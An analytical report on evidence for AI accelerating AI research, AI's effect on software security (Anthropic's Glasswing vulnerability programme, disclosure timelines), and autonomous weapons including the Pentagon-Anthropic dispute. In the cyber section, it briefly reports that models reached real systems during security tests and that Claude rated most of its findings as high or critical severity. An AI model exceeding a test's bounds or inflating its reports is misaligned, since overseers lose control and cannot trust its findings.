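The simplest test is whether progress keeps accelerating. If AI's speedup of AI research is compounding, Anthropic's scores in late 2027 should be rising well over twice as fast as they did before October 2025, without faster growth in computing power. If the speedup happened only once, the pace should level off near twice the earlier rate or fall back. Current benchmarks may not show the difference, because Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on many of them. METR or someone else will need harder ones, ideally including less clearly specified work.

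Results from unreleased models at several companies would help explain why the figure falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers are included. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind have accelerated as much as Anthropic internally, the lower figure mostly reflects what they chose to release. If they haven't, the difference comes from something particular to Anthropic or its index.

A company could test whether computing power limits AI research by giving some research teams more chips and others more AI agents. If the teams with more agents hardly got any faster, experiments would be the bottleneck. Outsiders could also calculate r if companies published estimates of algorithmic progress along with their research staff numbers and experimental computing power. The obstacle is secrecy rather than a lack of data, since METR has already seen some of this information at Anthropic.

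Measuring how much AI helps individual researchers has become harder. METR's early-2025 trial found that AI made experienced programmers about 20 per cent slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with METR's newer trial. Many programmers avoided it because they didn't want to work without AI, and it didn't reliably record how long tasks took, since some participants ran several agents at once. Surveys are not a good substitute. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at estimating their own speedup. A trial that compared the newest model with one from six months earlier might work better, since nobody would have to work without AI.

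If AI is making important contributions to model training on its own by late 2027 and the overall pace of progress still hasn't risen, Naam's case for diminishing returns will be much stronger. If the pace rises before AI does this, while people are still directing the work, the feedback loop needs less automation than most of its believers have assumed.

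## How much of research AI can do

Naam doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, partly because AI automates only short pieces of the research process. AI research should be easier to automate than laboratory or clinical work, because its experiments run on computers, but it still involves several kinds of work. For example, a team that wants a model to spend less computation on easy questions has to decide whether the problem is worth its time, design an experiment, write the code, run it and interpret the result.

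| Step | In this example | How anyone can tell whether it went well |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Deciding that wasted computation matters more than, say, poor memory | Only later, often after months, if the answer turns out to be useful |
| Designing the experiment | Picking a possible fix, a small model to try it on and a fair comparison | The experiment gives a score, but a fix that works in a small model may fail in a large one |
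| Coding | Changing the training program | Tests give an answer within minutes |
| Running | Watching the training and restarting it after faults | Faults usually show up quickly |
| Judging the result | Deciding whether a 1 per cent gain is real and worth pursuing | Repeat runs can rule out luck, but its importance takes longer to establish |

Coding and running experiments are mostly checkable tasks, meaning that someone can verify the result quickly and with little effort. Choosing a research question is not checkable in this way, and the other two steps fall in between.

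### Why training favours checkable work

Much of AI's recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. This requires many attempts and a score that developers can trust. If a test takes one minute, a thousand computers can score more than a million attempts in a day. A research direction that takes a year to evaluate gives only one score in that time, and the score partly reflects luck. Developers could ask people to rate research ideas instead, but a model might then learn to propose ideas that only sound good.

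Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It did not find the same acceleration on the WeirdML V2 test, whose format recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. This is consistent with the explanation that reinforcement learning drove the acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test and could have missed a change.

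### How a time horizon is measured

METR's time horizon puts very different tasks on one scale, the time skilled people need to complete them. METR measures or estimates that time for each task, then records how often an AI succeeds. AI usually fails more often on longer tasks, so METR fits a smooth curve to the results and finds the task length at which the AI's predicted success rate is 50 per cent. That length is the AI's time horizon. It refers to human working time, and the AI itself might finish such a task in minutes.

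The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, H is the 50 per cent horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is always shorter than H, because an AI has to be given easier tasks to succeed more often. METR's original figures for OpenAI's model GPT-5, which tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. Those two points make k about 0.8 and fix the rest of the curve.

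| Time a person needs | GPT-5's chance of success on this curve |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

Which horizon matters depends on the consequences of a failure. If a failed attempt is obvious, a researcher can run the agent again, and a 50 per cent success rate is very useful. If an error could go unnoticed and spoil a month of experiments, even 80 per cent is too low. The difference between solving a task sometimes and solving it reliably was still large in early 2026. METR's collection included 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably.

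The horizons are rough estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. When METR revised the set of tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon rose by 55 per cent to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model had not changed.

A few tasks can also distort the curve. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeded at nearly 60 per cent of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes. This is probably because it failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, where METR had only six samples, mostly from hacking contests.

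The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A plausible systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could bias the trend.

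Increasing task length by the same factor doesn't always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Progress could be accelerating even if the doubling time stays steady, because later doublings require a bigger improvement than some earlier ones did.

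### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its new task collection includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, so AI would be completing ten-week tasks by November 2027.

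The models did much worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, or tests of what AI can do, and had its own researchers score the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

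Designing evaluations matters because Genewein and colleagues identified the lack of good tests for very capable systems as an obstacle to recursive improvement, and an AI that can't design such tests can't remove that obstacle. But one kind of design task, scored by one organisation's staff, is a small sample for assessing AI's research judgement in general. Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised by the results, but that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

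### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI has more direct evidence about real research, because its researchers now delegate a lot of work to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, groups the delegated tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share that agents completed without anyone stepping in.

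| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models may not account for all of this improvement. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so researchers may also have learned which jobs to hand over. The success rates leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The Rundown AI also reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help.

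Success also varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) puts it at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Tests can check much of that code, so a task can be checkable and still be too hard for current agents. If training works best on checkable tasks, however, developers can expect to reduce this weakness.

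OpenAI already uses the agents for a large part of its work. In October they ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some used up to $23,000 worth. These figures measure activity rather than useful output, but researchers evidently value the help. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents.

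They still have to supervise the agents closely. In interviews they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", or low-quality AI output. Checking can be laborious even in mathematics. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

The interviews also suggest that AI's role in producing ideas is growing. OpenAI's researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the main stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These accounts are the most direct sign that AI is contributing to the hardest part of research, but they come from a few people who like the tool they used.

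Anthropic reports a similar shift using a different measure. It estimates that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude counts as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind the estimate.

### The gap between tests and real work

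Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data from inside the companies contradicts the forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He estimates the METR horizon that would normally go with a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and compares it with the horizon implied by the company's data on real work. At 80 per cent success, the test-based estimate is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizon in the original *AI 2027* forecast is 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

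Naam extrapolates an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI available on 1 September. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which must therefore be only about 12 minutes, even though OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours. Naam also finds that the internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that ECI may not be the right measure. Any error in converting ECI scores into task lengths directly affects the comparison. METR's latest results allow a rough check without ECI. If GPT-6 Astra's one-week horizon is for 50 per cent success, and its 80 per cent horizon is shorter by the same factor as GPT-5's, the 80 per cent horizon is about seven hours, or about 36 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. This supports a gap of roughly the size Naam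 found for matched models, but suggests that his 26.7-hour extrapolation is too long.

Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals. This can't explain the 33-fold gap, because that comparison uses OpenAI's models on both sides. Such a lead could explain part of the 133-fold gap, which would mean that Anthropic's agents handle real work better than OpenAI's do. Naam has little data to test this and blames Anthropic for making METR redact the strongest evidence from its assessment of the company.

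The objection about impossible tasks undermines his numbers more. METR removes or corrects tasks that have confusing instructions or faulty scoring, but a busy researcher may well ask for something that nobody could do. Suppose 15 per cent of requests are impossible. To succeed at 80 per cent of all requests, an agent has to succeed at 94 per cent of the possible ones, which it can do only if they are very short. On GPT-5's curve, the 80 per cent horizon would fall from 25 minutes to less than 5, while the 50 per cent horizon would fall only from 137 minutes to about 88. If 20 per cent of requests were impossible, no agent could have an 80 per cent horizon.

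The 50 per cent horizons are therefore a fairer comparison. OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50 per cent horizon on real work is probably no more than about three hours. A working week is more than ten times as long. Naam is right that test results greatly exaggerate what agents can do unaided in a company, but his figure of 33 probably overstates the gap. His evidence of slow growth is weaker, because researchers may give better agents harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

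### A test of experimental judgement

Naam's comparison concerns how much work agents can finish, while *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether AI can decide which experiments to run. It uses eight new AI research problems, such as choosing data to train a model on or making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI or person being tested decides what to try and reads the results, but Claude Opus 4.8 writes all the code, so a good programmer has no advantage.

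Each attempt can use one powerful chip for up to 40 hours and last up to five days. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about their field. At least two experts attempted each problem without using AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each problem became the standard for comparison.

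Jaffe and Sherburn then measured how much computing time an AI needed to match a given result. An AI that took 20 hours to reach a score the best expert reached in 40 was twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert standard, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before then, doubling took 14 months.

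The quality of models' final results relative to the experts' has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months throughout with no clear acceleration. Recent progress has therefore mostly been in reaching good solutions sooner. That still matters a great deal if computing power limits research, because doubling the value of each experiment is like doubling the number of chips. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if the trend applied to research at the leading companies, the median date for superintelligence in the AI Futures Project's model would move from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast.

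The problems were easier to judge than most real research. Each had a clear goal, required only one chip, and had a score that usually took less than ten minutes to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two older models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency roughly halved. With so few problems, the drop was not statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the AI, because the experts it was measured against could see their scores.

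The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was more than chance. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' final solutions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the research literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The experts' solutions contained no new components either, so this result alone doesn't show that the models were less original. Of the experts' solutions, 92 per cent used existing methods alone or in new combinations, and the other 8 per cent changed part of an existing method.

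### What would show that the gap has closed

AI already matches experts at one important part of research: choosing the next experiment when someone else has set the problem and the score. It is weaker at deciding whether a result is real, but that should be fairly easy to train, because repeating the experiment shows whether the judgement was right. It falls further short at deciding what is worth studying or measuring. The clearest evidence of this weakness comes from METR's evaluation-design task, since TasteVal didn't test that skill.

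A convincing test would give AI systems and experienced research teams the same budget and a broad aim, such as making training cheaper, but no score to optimize. Each would choose its own questions. Reviewers who didn't know which results came from AI would pick the most promising ones, and a company would try them in a full-sized model. If the AI systems' results held up there as often as those of the best human teams, over dozens of projects, AI would have matched those teams at this kind of research.

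METR could run a smaller version much sooner by mixing AI-designed evaluations with ones from its own staff, hiding who wrote them, and counting how many of each its researchers chose to use. A longer time horizon alone would not be enough, because even a task that takes a person a year can come with exact instructions and a reliable test.

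## Cyber security

AI is well suited to finding security flaws in software because it can often check a suspected flaw by running the program. These flaws, called vulnerabilities, are mistakes that let someone do what the program's owner never intended, such as read private files. An exploit is a way to use a vulnerability, and a patch is a change that removes it. Attackers and defenders can use the same AI, so forecasters disagree about its effect on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more when both put in equal effort.

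### From a flaw to an installed fix

To fix a flaw in a program, defenders have to find it, confirm that it is real and report it to the maintainers, who write and release a patch. Every user then has to install the patch. Attackers only have to find the flaw, or read about it, and build an exploit, which they can use against anyone who has not yet installed the patch.

| Step | What AI speeds up | What still waits for people |
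|---|---|---|
| Finding | Reading code and testing suspicions, in many programs at once | Deciding where to look and paying for the search |
| Confirming and reporting | Demonstrating that a flaw is real | Independent checks, severity ratings and removing duplicates |
| Fixing | Drafting a patch | Making sure that the patch breaks nothing else |
| Installing | Little so far | Testing the new version and interrupting a working system |
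| Attacking | Building an exploit | Choosing targets and profiting from a break-in |

Project Glasswing has produced the fullest public record of this process. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 along with a preview of Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release to everyone at once. According to Techdirt's *AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), more than 40 large technology companies got early access, with $100 million in credits to search for flaws in their own products and in the shared software that others depend on. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix the most important programs before attackers had anything as good.

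Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse and whose maintainers are often volunteers. It publishes the results on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that AI found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

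Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without the outside check. It says that human review is the bottleneck, and that some confirmed flaws are still unreported because nobody has had time to report them.

The backlog of reported flaws without a patch has tripled since May, to about 4,460. That month, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gave totals of 1,596 reports and 97 patches. Reports have since arrived between six and seven times as fast as patches. At the rate of patching since May, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if no new reports came in. This estimate somewhat exaggerates the problem, because some reports are duplicates, mistaken or too minor to act on.

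Critics cite a lower number of fixes. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a count by the security company VulnCheck of 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic's figure of 629 is higher because it includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report, while VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Maintainers have fixed about 4 per cent of the reported flaws by VulnCheck's count and about 12 per cent by Anthropic's.

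The quality of the reports is part of the reason. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used data transfer program. Of 34 recent Anthropic reports about curl, he decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones, while nine were awaiting a decision. An analysis cited by VulnCheck found that Claude rated the severity of 91.5 per cent of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that checks every finding and supplies evidence before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 findings, which suggests that careful checking is scarcer than the ability to write patches.

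A patch protects only the computers it is installed on. A summary of research by Anthropic attributes a large share of real-world harm to flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. Techdirt doubts that Glasswing can do much for the old systems in dentists' offices, hospitals and town halls, which may have nobody to update them.

### How long defenders have

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw usually keeps it secret for a fixed period so that maintainers can fix it, and then publishes the details. This works best if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. Anthropic says in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it can no longer rely on this, because a flaw that one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another. From January 2027 it will cut the usual period from 90 days to 30 for the more severe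 flaws and 45 for the rest.

A shorter disclosure deadline puts pressure on maintainers to act, but if they miss it, publication reveals the flaw to attackers before it is fixed. Some repairs can't be rushed, such as those to software that runs critical infrastructure or those that require a change to a shared technical standard. For these, Anthropic will agree a timetable with the supplier.

When attackers exploit a published security flaw, they usually start within a week. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 flaws that attackers used between late 2024 and mid-2026. Attacks began within a day of publication for 36 per cent of these flaws and within the week for another 27 per cent. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports a similar share for the first week from the security company Rapid7. Both companies sell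 protection against such attacks, and their figures leave out the great majority of flaws, which attackers never use.

A small organisation may have little time to fix a software flaw once it is made public. VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, a free program for medical records, on 8 November 2026, and set up decoy servers to watch for attacks. The first attack came the next day, according to *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026). A clinic that updates its software once a month would have been exposed for weeks.

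### Familiar attacks at lower cost

On the incremental path, criminals keep using deceptive emails, stolen passwords and unpatched programs. AI makes these attacks faster and cheaper and lets less skilled people carry them out, but it also helps defenders. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told Computer Weekly that his biggest worry for now was the spread of powerful cyber tools to new groups.

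In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests offers limited protection, because the model often can't tell whether a persuasive email is for marketing or fraud. They therefore favour putting defences where attacks arrive, for example in email filters and browsers. They also expect AI that finds software flaws to help defenders, as earlier automated tools have.

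This expectation is reasonable because a software company can search its own code before anyone else sees it, and a single patch can protect every customer who installs it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier Claude model found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser within two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

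Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, disagrees. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises the argument Chismon made in September. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success when an exploit works, which automated tools need. Defenders often get no such signal, because a quiet network may be secure or may not have been attacked yet.

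Chismon adds that an attacker usually loses little when an attack fails, but a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. He recommends starting with low-risk work, such as having AI summarise reports of new threats, and judging other uses partly by how easily someone could reverse them. The NCSC is building an AI defence system for government networks, but he says such systems aren't yet ready to rely on.

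The two arguments mostly apply to different defenders. A company that writes software gets a clear signal when it patches a flaw, since it can check that the exploit no longer works and that the program still passes its tests. A hospital that runs the software can't test a patch as easily, and it can't stop treating patients while it experiments. AI could therefore make new software much safer while organisations that use older software fall further behind.

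### If one side gets far ahead

People who expect superintelligence can foresee two opposite outcomes. An attacker whose AI is far ahead of everyone else's could break into almost any system, or defenders could use AI that capable to remove nearly every flaw and prove that the most important software is correct.

| Outcome | What it assumes about flaws | Who has to get the ability first |
|---|---|---|
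| An attacker can enter almost any system | There are so many that defenders always miss some, or new code adds them as fast as people fix them | An attacker, or both sides at once while patches are still waiting |
| Defenders close nearly every way in | There are few enough to find and fix, or better methods prevent whole kinds of flaw | Defenders, with a lead long enough to install the fixes |

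The number of flaws matters because an attacker may need only one. Suppose a program has N serious flaws, defenders have fixed a share d of them, and an attacker has a chance a of finding any given flaw. If the two searches are independent, then

chance that the attacker finds an unfixed flaw = 1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^N

The table assumes that the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of finding each flaw.

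| Share that defenders have fixed | If the program had 20 flaws | If it had 1,000 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 64% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 39% |

Fixing 99 per cent of a program's flaws makes it fairly safe if it had 20 flaws, but hardly helps if it had 1,000. This assumes that attackers and defenders search for flaws independently, which they don't in practice. If both sides use similar AI, the attacker will mostly find flaws that defenders have already found, which helps defenders who have installed the fixes. An attacker with much better AI would find the flaws that the defenders' tools missed.

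Defenders can also protect software against flaws they haven't found by removing features that outsiders can reach but hardly anyone needs. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic used Claude for this in 25 open-source projects. The security researcher Halvar Flake commented that reducing what attackers can reach is the one thing that reliably works.

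Engineers can write a precise specification of what a program must and must not do, then prove mathematically that the code meets it for every possible input. In 2009, a research team in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. seL4 had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. Most important programs are far larger, so such proofs have remained rare. AI could change that, because it has already produced many difficult proofs in mathematics, and a computer can check each proof automatically.

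However, a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so a proven program can still allow something the engineers forgot to forbid. A proof also does not protect a company whose employee gives away a password. The defenders' version of the superintelligence trajectory therefore depends on replacing old software and changing how people work, which are the slow steps in Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion.

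### Claude Mythos as a test

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates the ability to find flaws from the ability to exploit them. To measure the ability to exploit flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which involve building exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

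Mythos Preview's advantage at finding flaws was less clear. Disclosures of severe flaws by 21 major organisations rose to 2.4 times their 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Glasswing also paid for far more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

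The curl result gives defenders some hope because it suggests that repeated searches can find nearly all the flaws that current AI can detect in a well-kept program. Duplicate findings also suggest this. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that duplicates in Anthropic's records rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. If different searchers keep finding the same flaws, there may be a limited number they can find. However, part of the increase may come from how Anthropic updates its records, and a more capable model could find other flaws.

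Mythos has also shown how short a defender's lead can be. A model on Epoch AI's earlier trend would have matched the preview's skill at exploits by about November 2026. By then, maintainers had patched only 629 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Private companies in Glasswing may have done much better, but they don't publish comparable figures. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic reorganised the programme into three levels of access in October.

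Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found rapid progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and it later reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded that trend. But the tests AISI describes showed only that Mythos Preview could exploit poorly protected systems. The institute had not yet tested models against networks with active monitoring and people responding to an attack. According to Martin, models from several companies also reached real systems during security tests over the summer.

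### Flaws and attacks in 2026

The number of flaws newly recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, according to a VulnCheck count reported in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). The total for all of 2025 was 48,150. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI searches. Some of the growth is because more organisations can now file records, a change noted by the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation.

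The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent, but the total has doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, from roughly 700 to 1,400. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites Google figures that also show exploitation growing by almost 100 per cent. The Zero Day Clock warns against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number recorded, because changes in record-keeping affect the two counts differently. The number of exploited flaws is a better guide to harm than the share.

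Attackers have so far used few of the flaws that AI has found. VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 publicly recorded flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. This counts against predictions of immediate catastrophe, but it is weak evidence about a future attacker, because Anthropic told maintainers about these flaws so that they could fix them, whereas an attacker would keep a discovery secret.

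On 22 September, Martin wrote that software makers had released patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. This can be true even if the number of exploited flaws has doubled, because that number doesn't measure how often attackers use each one.

So far, this evidence fits the incremental view better, because no known attacker can enter well-defended systems at will. That doesn't rule out the superintelligence view, which concerns AI far more capable than anything criminals can now use.

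## Autonomous weapons and the military balance

An autonomous weapon can find, select and strike a target on its own once someone has activated it. The definition depends on what the weapon does without a person, not on how intelligent it is. An advanced drone isn't autonomous if a pilot steers it and decides when to fire. The Harpy, a fairly simple Israeli drone from the 1990s, is autonomous because it circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives onto it.

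| System | Who finds the target | Who selects it | Who carries out the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | A person | A person | A person |
| Drone that steers itself at the end of its flight | A person | A person | Software |
| Target-recommendation system | Software | Software suggests, a person approves | A person, using a separate weapon |
| Harpy | Software | Software | Software |

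Narrow AI is enough for every step in the table. Software that recognises a tank in a video doesn't have to understand language or plan a campaign. In Ukraine, some drones lock onto a target the pilot has chosen and steer themselves for the last stretch, so they can still hit it if jamming cuts the radio link. Letting the software choose the target too is a small technical step if the army accepts more mistakes. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflicts, though such drones are not yet in wide use.

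Target-recommendation systems leave the decision to a person, at least formally. Examples include Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to identify suspected militants, and the Pentagon's Project Maven. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* recounts the worry that operators simply keep clicking "Accept". It leaves open whether this is fair, for lack of inside knowledge, and allows that both systems may have made people better at choosing targets.

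The human check matters because even an accurate system can flag many civilians. Suppose a system screens a million people, of whom 10,000 are fighters, and classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly. It would flag 9,000 fighters and 99,000 civilians. Even at 99 per cent accuracy, half of the people it flagged would be civilians. An operator can correct this only with enough time and some independent information about each person.

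### Cheaper weapons and faster decisions

On the incremental path, AI makes cheap weapons accurate enough to use in large numbers. An army with $1 million could buy ten missiles at $100,000 each, of which eight might hit, or 500 drones at $2,000 each. If one drone in ten got through, 50 would hit, although each would do less damage than a missile. If better guidance software got one in five through, the same 500 drones would score 100 hits.

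AI also speeds up decisions, which helps an army under attack but makes accidents more dangerous. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that automation leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI may overlook things that people grasp intuitively, and an enemy may be able to manipulate it. If two countries' automated defences respond to each other's errors, they could exchange fire before anyone knows what happened.

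The advantage should go to whoever adopts AI well, which is not necessarily whoever invents it. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026), a report on a workshop with Canadian officials, lists among the risks military decline from slow adoption and the gradual displacement of human decision-makers from excessive adoption. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who expect superintelligence, also see adoption as the hard part. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they describe designing military drones as a manageable technical problem and consider it much harder to secure supply chains, reorganise armed forces around AI and keep meaningful human control.

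### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of target may have exercised enough judgement.

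Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It later sought assurances that its model Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States, but the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. The dispute became public in February 2026, when President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk, Huamani reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

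Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the government. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she called the designation "unlawful retaliation". She found that the government wanted to make an example of the company for criticising it and had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

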